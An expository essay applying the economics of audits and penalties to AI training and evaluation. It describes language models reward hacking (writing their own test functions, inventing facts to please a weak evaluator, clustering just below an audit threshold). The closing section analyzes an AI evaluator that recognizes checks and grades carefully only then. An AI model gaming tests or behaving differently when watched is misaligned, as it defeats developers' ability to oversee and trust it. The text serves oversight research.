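Random assignment of auditors probably made the re-checks more effective. If factories had still chosen their own auditors, those known for leniency would have continued to attract clients and might have risked a re-check to keep them. Fixed payment from a central fund removed a similar temptation. These are good reasons to use the measures together, but a cheaper combination might also have worked.

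Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospitals in Buenos Aires by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The efficiency-wage formula predicts this result.

The re-check rate stayed at 20 percent throughout the Gujarat experiment, so a regulator cannot tell from the results whether re-checking 5 percent of readings would have worked nearly as well, or whether re-checking 40 percent would have removed the remaining false reports.

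## Can a severe penalty make up for rare checks?

A regulator that cannot afford to re-check one reading in five could check fewer and punish false readings more severely. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, worked out when this makes sense. Suppose people care only about the expected penalty, which is the audit probability *p* multiplied by the penalty *F*. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 then deters them as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000. If there are 10,000 people to watch and each check costs 50, the second policy requires ten checks instead of 1,000 and costs 500 instead of 50,000.

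Becker concluded that if offenders respond only to the expected penalty, society loses least by moving *p* "arbitrarily close to zero" and raising *F* to match. He thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching few offenders. But he also noted that juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe.

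The argument assumes that the authority chooses *p* and keeps to it. In the inspection game described earlier, an inspector who cannot commit to a value of *p* checks less often when the penalty rises, and violations stay the same.

### Why the largest penalty may not be the best

Nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. If people own 5,000 each and the expected penalty has to be 100, the audit probability cannot fall below 2 percent. The efficiency wage *g*/*p* results from the same limit. A government can also threaten prison, but *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) recommends this only where the largest possible fine deters too little, because prison costs the public money and is unpleasant for the prisoner.

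Many real fines are far below this limit. Polinsky and Shavell note that the US tax authority audited 1.7 percent of individual returns in 1995 and usually charged the unpaid tax plus a 20 percent penalty. Someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to lose about two cents through audits, though this leaves out cases where the authority compares a return with an employer's report. They think authorities could double many fines, check less often and deter just as many people.

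False convictions can take the same total from honest people under rare checks with severe fines as under frequent checks with mild ones. Suppose that 2 percent of checks on honest people wrongly find an offence. If an authority checks half of 10,000 honest people and fines offenders 200, about 100 honest people pay 200 each. If it checks 1 percent and fines offenders 10,000, about two honest people pay 10,000 each. The total is 20,000 either way, so mistakes alone give no reason to prefer the milder penalty. They do if people dislike risk, because losing 10,000 may then hurt one person more than losing 200 each hurts fifty people.

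Risk aversion makes a rare, heavy penalty a better deterrent, because people will give up more to avoid a small chance of ruin. But some people offend anyway, and because they dislike risk, exposure to a heavy penalty is a burden on them. Becker counted only income in his measure of social loss and concluded that risk aversion strengthens the case for rare checks. Polinsky and Shavell also count the burden of risk, and find that the best fine is then generally below the maximum.

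A severe penalty for a small offence can also lead people to commit a large one instead. Suppose a factory would save 210 by dumping a little waste in a river and 300 by dumping a lot. If the audit probability is 20 percent and the fine is 1,000 for either, the expected fine is 200, so the factory gains 10 from the small offence and 100 from the large one, and dumps a lot. Halving the fine for the small offence raises its gain to 110, so the factory dumps only a little. Economists call this marginal deterrence. But because the expected fine for the small offence is now only 100, another factory that would save 150 by dumping a little, and previously dumped nothing, will start.

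One patrol may also find many kinds of offence. Suppose people own 1,000 each, so no fine can exceed that, and a serious offence causes harm of 200. The patrol must then catch about a fifth of serious offenders to make the expected fine match the harm. If it also catches a fifth of people who commit a minor offence that causes harm of 10, a fine of 50 is enough for them. Raising that fine to 1,000 would save nothing, because the authority still needs the patrol for the serious offence.

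### Does certainty deter more than severity?

Researchers who study crime have mostly found that Becker's two quantities are not interchangeable. Nagin reviews the evidence in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes Nagin's work for US policymakers, describes certainty as "vastly more powerful". It adds that even draconian punishment deters poorly if criminals think they have only a slim chance of getting caught. Becker's cheapest policy would create this situation.

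Becker already knew of the general pattern and explained it by supposing that offenders like risk. Someone who likes risk prefers a small chance of a large fine to a large chance of a small one when the average fine is the same.

Polinsky and Shavell give a more ordinary explanation for prison sentences, that people care less about years further away. Suppose each year in prison matters 10 percent less to an offender than the year before. Twenty years then feel only about 8.8 times as bad as one, so a 5 percent chance of twenty years deters only 0.44 times as much as one certain year, even though the average sentence is the same. The first year may also bring most of the shame, which further reduces the effect of a long sentence.

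Neither explanation applies directly to a fine or a lost job, so the evidence on crime does not show that heavy penalties would fail everywhere. Durlauf and Nagin compare the effects of certainty and severity while holding the expected penalty (the probability multiplied by the sentence) constant. Researchers have since used the same approach to train language models.

### Paying more and inspecting less

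A principal can also inspect less often by offering a larger reward instead of a larger penalty. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who pays a company for answers from an AI model. The company can secretly use a cheaper model, and the customer can pay for a closer evaluation of the answer.

In one example, the better model produces work worth 2 to the customer and costs the company 1 to run, while the cheap model costs nothing and produces nothing useful. An inspection costs the customer 1 and reveals which model the company used. If the customer always inspects and pays 1 for good work, the customer spends 2 in total and gains nothing.

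Now suppose the customer commits to inspecting with probability *p*, and pays 1/*p* only if an inspection finds good work. The company still receives 1 on average, so using the better model remains worthwhile. The customer spends *p* on inspections on average and keeps 1 − *p*. With a 10 percent chance of inspection, the customer pays 10 for confirmed good work and keeps 0.9. With a 0.1 percent chance, the payment is 1,000 and the customer keeps 0.999. There is no best contract, because the customer can always gain by inspecting less and paying more, but if inspections stopped altogether, the company would switch to the cheap model.

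Limited liability does not prevent this, because the company never pays anything. In the simple version of Calvo and Wellisz's model, the firm pays *g*/*p* to everyone it does not catch shirking, so rare checks are expensive. Here the customer pays 1/*p* only after confirming good work, as Rahman's principal does with Friday.

Saig and colleagues regard the result as a sign that the model leaves something out. The customer may not have 1,000 to pay, and even a slightly risk-averse company would want extra compensation for such a gamble. They show that a best contract exists under either of two restrictions. The first is that the customer cannot commit to an inspection probability, and so will choose at random only if inspecting and not inspecting are equally costly. The second is that an inspection can never increase the payment.

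In the example, either restriction again leaves the customer with nothing. Under the second, the customer must pay at least 1/*p* even without an inspection, so the total cost is 1/*p* + *p*, which is never below 2. In other cases, random inspection still saves some money under these restrictions.

### How a rare check can correct a training score

A developer who trains a model with a cheap score and an expensive but more accurate check has a similar choice. The cheap score might come from an AI evaluator, and the check from a person or a longer set of tests. Let *d* be the accurate score minus the cheap one, which is the correction a check would make. If the cheap score is 1 and the accurate score is 0, *d* is −1.

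If the developer checks each answer with probability *p*, adding only *d* after a check would correct too little on average. Inverse-probability weighting adds *d*/*p* after a check and nothing otherwise. The average correction is then

p × (d/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = d

which is what the developer would get by checking every answer. Becker's trade-off works in the same way, since checks a tenth as frequent need penalties ten times as large.

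The average is right, but the individual corrections vary a great deal. Their variance is the average of the squared correction minus the square of the average correction:

p × (d/p)² − d² = d²(1 − p)/p

For an error of size 1, this gives the following figures:

| Audit probability | Size of correction after a check | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
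| 10% | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 31.6 |

At an audit probability of 1 percent, the standard deviation of the correction to a single answer is about ten times the error. Averaging over many answers reduces this noise. If 9,900 answers have the same error and the developer decides separately whether to check each one, the standard deviation of their average correction is 0.1 times the error. But training adjusts the model after each batch of answers. In a batch of 512, about five answers would get a check, and the standard deviation of the average would be 0.44 times the error. Some adjustments would be more than twice as large as needed, and others would not correct the error at all.

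### When a larger penalty has no effect

Many developers use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of *K* answers to the same question. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

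The division puts a limit on the effect of any penalty. Suppose one answer has a score of −R and the others have 0. The average is −R/K, so the penalized answer is R(K − 1)/K below it. The standard deviation, calculated with K − 1 in the denominator, is R/√K. Dividing one by the other gives

−[R(K − 1)/K] ÷ (R/√K) = −(K − 1)/√K

This limit does not depend on *R*, so a penalty of a million has no more effect than a penalty of one. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no answer in any group can fall below the limit, which is about −2.47 for a group of eight and −3.75 for a group of 16.

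A very rare check therefore loses almost all its force. Suppose that one answer in a group of 16 is a hack, meaning that it passes a cheap test without doing the task, and the other 15 fail. If nobody checks the hack, its normalized score is +3.75. If a check catches it, the score is −3.75, provided the penalty puts it below the failures. The average is

3.75 × (1 − p) − 3.75 × p = 3.75 × (1 − 2p)

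which is positive whenever *p* is below one half. At an audit probability of 1 percent it is 3.675, almost the same as with no checks, whatever the penalty.

A large penalty for one caught hack can also raise the normalized scores of the hacks that escape, because it lowers the group's average. Li and colleagues calculate an example with four hacks and four honest failures, in which a check catches one hack and lowers its score to −5.94. The caught hack gets a normalized score of −2.42, but the other three hacks get +0.59, more than the +0.17 that the honest failures get, so training reinforces the hacks that escaped.

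Developers can avoid this problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. They can also use a method from Nazmus Sakib and colleagues, which normalizes the scores first and then applies the weighting to the change that a check makes. Either approach restores the right average correction, but rare checks still add noise.

### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's claim in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by changing the audit probability and the penalty in opposite directions. They trained a small language model to score well with an evaluator of similar size, and used the average score from two larger evaluators as the accurate measure. Without audits, training produced large gains in the small evaluator's score across different combinations of models and small evaluators, but 41 to 66 percent of those gains did not appear in the accurate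 measure.

The models learned to do whatever their evaluator rewarded. One evaluator favoured confident details, and models trained with it invented facts about non-existent laws, novels and towns in 97 to 100 percent of tests. Models trained with another evaluator often avoided factual questions by explaining how to look up the answer.

Wang and colleagues ran the audit experiment with one combination of model and evaluator. An audited answer received its accurate score instead of the rough one, minus a penalty. The penalty was *F* times the amount by which the rough score exceeded the accurate one, above a tolerance. They kept *p* × *F* equal to 1, where *p* is the probability of an audit, so the average penalty for a given excess was the same at every audit probability. Two AI judges then compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers from before this training.

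| Audits | Share of answers audited | Fine multiplier F | Judges prefer the trained model | Gain in cheap score not matched by accurate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Random, accurate score but no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
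| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

Frequent audits with mild penalties produced better answers than rare audits with severe penalties, which were barely better than no audits. Across the three random conditions with fines, a tenfold increase in the audit probability raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points, with a range of 1.6 to 6.5. Most of the improvement came from raising the probability from 2 to 5 percent. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent quadrupled the number of audits and added only another half a percentage point.

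Rare severe audits did halve the part of the gain in the evaluator's score that didn't reflect better answers. They therefore reduced exploitation of the evaluator, but the answers did not get much better, probably because of noise. Wang and colleagues did not divide scores by the group's standard deviation, so severe fines kept their full size. The most extreme negative score, relative to other answers to the same prompt, was −28.7 with rare severe audits, −7.5 with frequent mild ones and −1.3 with none. A few fined answers could therefore dominate an adjustment to the model. The result agrees with the research on crime, but the explanation differs, because noise can make rare penalties work badly in training without any taste for risk or discounting of the future.

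More frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, whether or not the fine deterred anything. At an audit probability of 5 percent, using the accurate score without a fine raised the win rate by 1.4 points, while using both together raised it by 4.3, so the fine seems to have mattered more at that rate. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison at 20 percent, where accurate scores could account for more of the benefit.

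### Can a model learn to stay below an audit threshold?

The targeted audits used a second cheap evaluator. An answer was audited whenever the main evaluator scored it higher than the second one did by more than a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to select 5 percent of the model's original answers. During training, the two evaluators increasingly disagreed, and the share rose to 8.2 percent, which raised the cost of the targeted audits. The cost of random audits did not rise in this way.

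If a threshold is fixed, the model can avoid crossing it. Economists look for this kind of avoidance in tax data by counting the people who report incomes just below the level where a higher rate or a stricter rule applies. An unusually large number, called bunching, suggests that people are adjusting their reports to the rule.

Wang and colleagues found 3.7 percent more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1 percent more under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid. The 3.6-point difference could be due to chance, since its range of −0.2 to 7.6 includes zero. The share of answers above the threshold also rose during training, so any avoidance was limited to answers near it.

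### Choosing which answers to audit

Li and colleagues trained models on tasks where they could cheat on a test. In the LeetCode experiment, a model answering programming problems could write its own test function, which the grader ran in place of the real tests. An answer got 3.5 points if it passed and 0.5 if it failed but was properly formatted. The model already cheated in about a quarter of its answers when the experiment began, and training continued for 40 steps.

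Li and colleagues compared random audits with a rule under which audits start with the groups that have the fewest passing answers and cover every passing answer in each selected group. In the main comparison, the audit budget covered a third of the answers that passed the initial test. An ordinary failure scored 0.5 and an answer caught cheating scored −2.5, so the penalty was as far below an ordinary failure as a score of 3.5 is above it.

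Training reinforces a hack most strongly when few other answers pass. In a group of 16 answers, a hack that passes has a normalized score of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, 1.68 if four pass, and 0.56 if twelve pass. Passing answers in the selected groups were also more likely to be hacks. Early in training, 55 to 63 percent of checks under this rule caught a hack, compared with 44 to 46 percent when the groups were chosen at random.

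Auditing the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. In the last ten steps, 36 to 52 percent of answers were hacks when groups were audited at random, and 46 to 56 percent were when individual answers were audited at random, compared with 53 percent without audits. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many checks, because fewer answers passed as cheating disappeared.

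Even with targeting, the rule needed a reasonable number of checks. When the audit budget fell from a third of passing answers to a tenth, the rule failed in both runs, with cheating at 40 and 45 percent. Li and colleagues then tried a penalty of −11.5 with the smaller budget. Cheating fell to 2 percent, then rose to 10 percent by the end of the run and to 45 percent within ten steps of further training. In another run, they instead multiplied the effect of each audit by 3.1 after normalization, and cheating almost disappeared. These results fit the limit on normalized penalties, but there was only one run of each.

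### Why one study favours random audits and the other does not

Wang and colleagues report that random audits were as efficient as targeted ones. Each thousand audits raised the win rate by about 0.28 points when random and 0.26 when targeted. Li and colleagues found that random audits failed where targeted ones succeeded. The two results differ mainly because the penalties differed in size.

In the Wang experiment, the fine grew as audits became rarer, so scoring more than an answer deserved did not pay on average once the excess was above the tolerance. In the LeetCode experiment, the penalty for a caught hack stayed at −2.5. At an audit probability of 33 percent, a hack earned

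3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52

on average, three times as much as an honest failure. Cheating would have stopped paying only at an audit probability above 50 percent. The random audits therefore failed because the expected penalty was too small, as Becker's theory predicts.

Li and colleagues also tested random audits with penalties scaled up by 1/*p*. In Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles where the model can cheat by changing the target number, these audits reduced cheating to below 1 percent in all three runs. But the models' accuracy on new puzzles was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted audits and the same budget rule. Checking every answer gave about the same accuracy as targeted audits, so the noise from the scaled penalties seems to have caused the loss.

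The studies also measured different things, with Wang and colleagues comparing the quality of answers and Li and colleagues looking mainly at cheating. In the LeetCode experiment, models trained with targeted and random audits solved about equally many new problems, even though the targeted group cheated in almost none of its answers and the random group in about half. In the Wang experiment, targeted audits left only 5 percent of the gain in the proxy score unmatched by better answers, compared with 21 percent for random audits with the same fine multiplier. In both studies, targeting therefore reduced exploitation more than it improved the answers.

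Even the equal gain in quality per audit overstates how well random audits compare with targeted ones, because extra random audits soon became less useful and the comparison sets 5 percent random auditing against 8.2 percent targeted auditing. Random auditing of 20 percent of answers checked 2.4 times as many answers as targeted auditing and still produced a slightly lower win rate. But the targeted audits also carried a higher expected fine, because they caught every answer above the threshold and still used a multiplier of 20. Their better results may therefore come partly from heavier punishment rather than from choosing the right answers to check.

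## What if the inspector cannot recognize bad work?

The simple version of the Calvo–Wellisz model assumes that a check always reveals whether someone worked. Real inspectors pass some bad work and reject some good work, and both mistakes weaken the incentive to work. The detection rate, *q*, is the chance that an inspector who checks bad work rejects it. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that an inspector who checks good work rejects it.

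### The wage when checks can be wrong

As before, working costs the employee *g*, and the firm withholds the wage *w* when a check finds shirking. An employee who works now loses the wage with probability *pf*, because the inspector may wrongly object. One who shirks loses it with probability *pq*. Working is at least as good when

(1 − pf)w − g ≥ (1 − pq)w, or w ≥ g / [p(q − f)]

In the table, *g* is 1, and *p* is 0.1 for the wage. The last column is for the earlier case of an owner who chooses how many people to supervise and checks one of them each period. It shows the output per worker above which the owner makes more by supervising than by working alone, if the owner keeps the wages that employees lose.

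| Inspector | q | f | q − f | Lowest wage | Output per worker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Fairly good | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 7.6 |
| Poor | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 35.9 |
| Guessing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | No wage is enough | No output is enough |

A firm whose workers each produce 5 could grow without limit under a perfect inspector, but with the fairly good inspector, its owner should work alone. A firm above the threshold can still grow without limit if its inspectors are equally good at every tier.

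Economists who study crime reached the same condition by treating courts as fallible inspectors. If people do not mind risk, punishing one more innocent person weakens deterrence as much as letting off one more guilty one. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested this in laboratory experiments where people could steal from one another. Both kinds of error led to more stealing, and wrongful punishment had the larger effect. Risk aversion can explain the difference, since a fine hurts an honest person more than a thief who has stolen money to help cover it.

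*The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* disputes the equal weighting for a different reason, which is that people who obey the law are less likely to end up in court. That objection matters when suspicion triggers the checks. Under random inspection, diligent and idle employees are equally likely to be audited, so the harm from false alarms is not reduced in this way.

### Why more checks may not help

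In the formula, doubling *p* helps as much as doubling *q* − *f*, so a firm can partly make up for a poor inspector by checking more often, but *p* cannot exceed 1. The poor inspector in the table creates only as much incentive by checking everyone in every period as a perfect inspector does by checking a tenth of the time. When *q* equals *f*, extra checks add no incentive, and when *f* is larger than *q*, each extra check makes shirking more attractive.

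An inspector who always objects has *q* and *f* both equal to 1, and so is no more useful than one who never looks. AI reviewers can behave this way. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed flawed claims. All 100 reviews in a sample contained some criticism, but only 44 identified the real flaw.

Checks also reward whatever looks good to the inspector. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined research papers written by AI agents, many of which reported real numbers from the wrong experiment. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers. A stricter program that also looked at the context certified only 23 percent of the numbers it checked, and 92 percent of those were sound. Most of the uncertified numbers were sound too, so a developer who penalized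 all of them would mostly punish good work.

Training a model on an inspector's verdicts can make the inspector less reliable, because it steers the model toward answers that the inspector wrongly accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. The judge scored every answer, so the audit probability was 100 percent. The scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. This happened faster with an even weaker judge.

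Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent when a program checked answers against a key. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge too, winning almost every time by writing longer criticisms.

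### When the top of the chain knows least

In a hierarchy, supervisors need to judge only the tier directly below them, so an owner who knows nothing about engineering could rely on a manager who does, if the owner can tell a good manager from a bad one. But the manager's job is to judge engineering correctly. The owner can count the hours a manager spends on inspections, as Calvo and Wellisz assume, but those hours don't show whether the manager's judgments are right.

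Suppose the owner makes skip-level inspections and penalizes the manager whenever they disagree. One piece of work in five is bad. The manager can always recognize bad work, while the owner catches only 40 percent of it and wrongly flags 10 percent of good work. The owner will disagree with an honest manager in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20 percent of checks. If the manager approves everything without looking, the owner will disagree in only 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 16 percent.

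The inspections therefore punish the manager for knowing more than the owner. Whenever the owner misses more than half of bad work, a manager who finds some is better off approving it, even without colluding. The same owner could still motivate the workers by checking them directly, since q − f is 0.3. A skip-level check can thus improve the workers' output while giving their manager a reason to approve bad work.

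An owner who cannot recognize bad work could require managers to point to the exact flaw, which may be easier to confirm than to find. The owner could also plant mistakes, as Rahman's principal does, and would then know the right verdict without any skill at inspection.

### How accurate are expert inspectors?

Mathematicians who grade the same proof often disagree. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI models on research-level mathematics, had several people independently grade answers to 18 questions. On a scale from 0 to 3, pairs of graders gave the same score 56 percent of the time and were within one point 90 percent of the time. They agreed 94 percent of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67 percent of the time on whether the reasoning contained a logical error.

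Some of the disagreements resemble the skip-level problem. The second grader usually knew less about the subject than the first, and sometimes rejected a solution because it cited a theorem the grader had never heard of.

Researchers can measure both error rates by planting mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. With inspectors this accurate and an audit probability of 0.1, the required wage would be about 29.

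False alarms become a bigger problem when the people or models under inspection are very good. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by AI models on six sets of physics questions. They blamed 194 on faulty questions or answer keys, 95 on the grader, and 19 on the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

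Even a good inspector can raise more false alarms than correct ones when most answers are right. If 95 percent of answers are right, an inspector who flags 90 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones will raise 9.5 false alarms and 4.5 correct ones per hundred answers. But the physics graders also often marked good answers wrong. After the physicists corrected the grading and removed faulty questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on one of the sets rose from 47 to 79 percent.

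### Do AI critics and debates help people check?

In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT found more mistakes than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from dividing the work between people and an AI rater. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time and the AI rater 87.7 percent. Having several people vote on each sentence the AI rater was least confident about, instead of using its rating, raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

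Showing those people the web evidence the AI rater found raised the figure to 91.3 percent. Also showing them its verdict and reasoning made them follow it when it was wrong. But once people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI rater's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Talking to a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, did not help.

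For a choice between two statements, the detection rate q equals the accuracy and the false-alarm rate f equals one minus the accuracy, so q − f rose from −0.17 to 0.15. Checks by these people would have rewarded false statements before the debate and weakly rewarded true ones after it.

AI judges gained less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 percent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a reason for such differences. A critic helped the judge in three of their five pairings of models. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, with little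 change in false alarms, and almost all of the benefit came from one critique.

Debate can also make AI checks much stricter. *VeRA* (2026) reports a test on 195 proposed answers to mathematical problems, 58 of which were correct. A single AI judge accepted about 25 wrong answers and rejected about 28 right ones. A debate among several AI agents accepted only three wrong answers but still rejected 21 right ones, and it needed up to 25 times as many model calls.

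An agreement rate can overstate how well an inspector detects bad work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with doctorates judged that 35 percent of 300 solutions by leading models used shortcuts. An AI auditor agreed with them 72 percent of the time, but an auditor that never reported a shortcut would have agreed 65 percent of the time. The published counts imply that the AI auditor caught roughly 65 percent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged about 25 percent of the other solutions.

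The table shows what the wage formula gives for these results when *g* is 1 and *p* is 0.1. The tasks differ too much to rank the inspectors by comparing rows.

| Inspector and task | q | f | Lowest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts checking AI ratings of videos (*EduPanel*) | 0.44 | 0.10 | 29 |
| People before a debate (Carro and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.59 | No wage is enough |
| People after a debate (Carro and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 66 |
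| AI auditor looking for shortcuts (*Right Answer, Wrong Method*) | 0.65 | 0.25 | 25 |
| One AI judge of mathematical answers (*VeRA*) | 0.82 | 0.48 | 29 |
| AI debate about the same answers (*VeRA*) | 0.98 | 0.36 | 16 |

A developer who knows *q* and *f* can correct an estimate of how many answers are bad, but the correction does not strengthen the incentive to produce good answers.

### How much does a panel of AI judges add?

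If judges made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among many of them would be far more reliable than one judge. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct.

Kohli measured how far the judges' mistakes coincided by the average correlation between them, φ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. A panel of *k* judges is then worth

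k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this is 9/4.128, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their mistakes coincide more. Panels of people were worth about twice as many independent votes as this panel.

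These were short, often ambiguous language questions, and the judges included older models such as GPT-4o. On more complex tasks, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three stronger models shared only 16 to 21 percent of their errors. Their errors may still be substantially correlated. If each model errs on 15 percent of items, and two models both err on a fifth of the items that either gets wrong, φ is about 0.22. The three models would then be worth about 2.1 independent votes, and adding more models like them would never raise the total to five.

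Other experiments also found little benefit from extra AI votes. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the majority of three AI judgments agreed with human labels no better than a single judgment did. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from increasing AI panels from three judges to seven, although voting did help when the judges were people.

People and AI reviewers may complement each other better because they notice different things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on software bugs, half of which human reviewers had caught before the code went into use. The best AI reviewer found 80 percent of the bugs that the human reviewers had caught and 64 percent of those they had missed. Together, the human reviewers and this AI reviewer would have caught about 82 percent of the bugs. In *PROBE* (2026), 10.8 percent of the bugs that people found appeared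 only in a particular computing environment, compared with 0.7 percent of those that AI agents found.

### When is checking easier than doing?

An inspector doesn't have to be as capable as the person who did the work. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is correct. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7 percent of questions correctly, yet a much stronger model agreed with 95.3 percent of its verdicts on other models' answers. Like other agreement rates, this one can overstate the ability to judge, because a model that calls most answers wrong will score well if most of them are wrong.

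The advantage is greatest when a machine can do the checking. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, however clever the author. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that ten machine-checked papers a year would be worth more than a hundred unchecked ones a day, because checking an ordinary research paper may be about as hard as writing it.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no surviving substantive error in the main results of one collection, but notes that the machine checks cover the statements as encoded, not every informal proof. Software tests are also easy to run, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

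Written arguments are harder to check. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the average grades an AI grader gave to models correlated closely with those of human experts, at 0.93 and 0.96. But averages hide mistakes on individual proofs, and the grader sometimes missed serious logical errors or marked down correct but unusual solutions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes another grader that accepted sophisticated arguments built on false claims. It made the most mistakes on proofs by o3, the OpenAI model it was based on.

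Checking is no easier than doing when both depend on the same missing knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI reviewers looked for bugs planted in short programs. They caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the bug and the reviewer. A reviewer can tell from the code that a program applies one flat tax rate where there should be several, but not that an insurer's contracts require the actual number of days in the year instead of a fixed 365. A written specification would let the reviewer catch the second bug, but someone who knows insurance has to write it.

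## Can an AI evaluator tell when it is being checked?

Calvo and Wellisz's firm can grow because employees cannot tell when a supervisor is checking them. They do know that checks happen and how likely one is; otherwise the efficiency wage would not motivate them. An AI evaluator is in the same position if it knows that people review its verdicts and how likely a review is. If it can also tell, while grading an item, that someone will review its verdict, it is under announced supervision and can grade those items carefully and the rest carelessly.

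An AI evaluator could learn to behave differently on checked items without any plan to deceive. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score on the items that people check. If those items look different from ordinary work, the model can learn a separate habit for each kind.

### How recognition weakens a check

Suppose people check a share *p* of verdicts, and the evaluator recognizes a share *r* of those checks and behaves well on them. Only the remaining checks can catch bad work, so the effective audit probability is

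p(1 − r)

In the table, people check 2 percent of verdicts. The evaluator gets 20 percent of verdicts wrong when it sees no sign of a check, and none wrong when it does.

| Share of checks recognized | Effective audit probability | Wrong verdicts among checked items | Wrong verdicts among all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 10% | 19.8% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 4% | 19.7% |
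| 95% | 0.1% | 1% | 19.6% |

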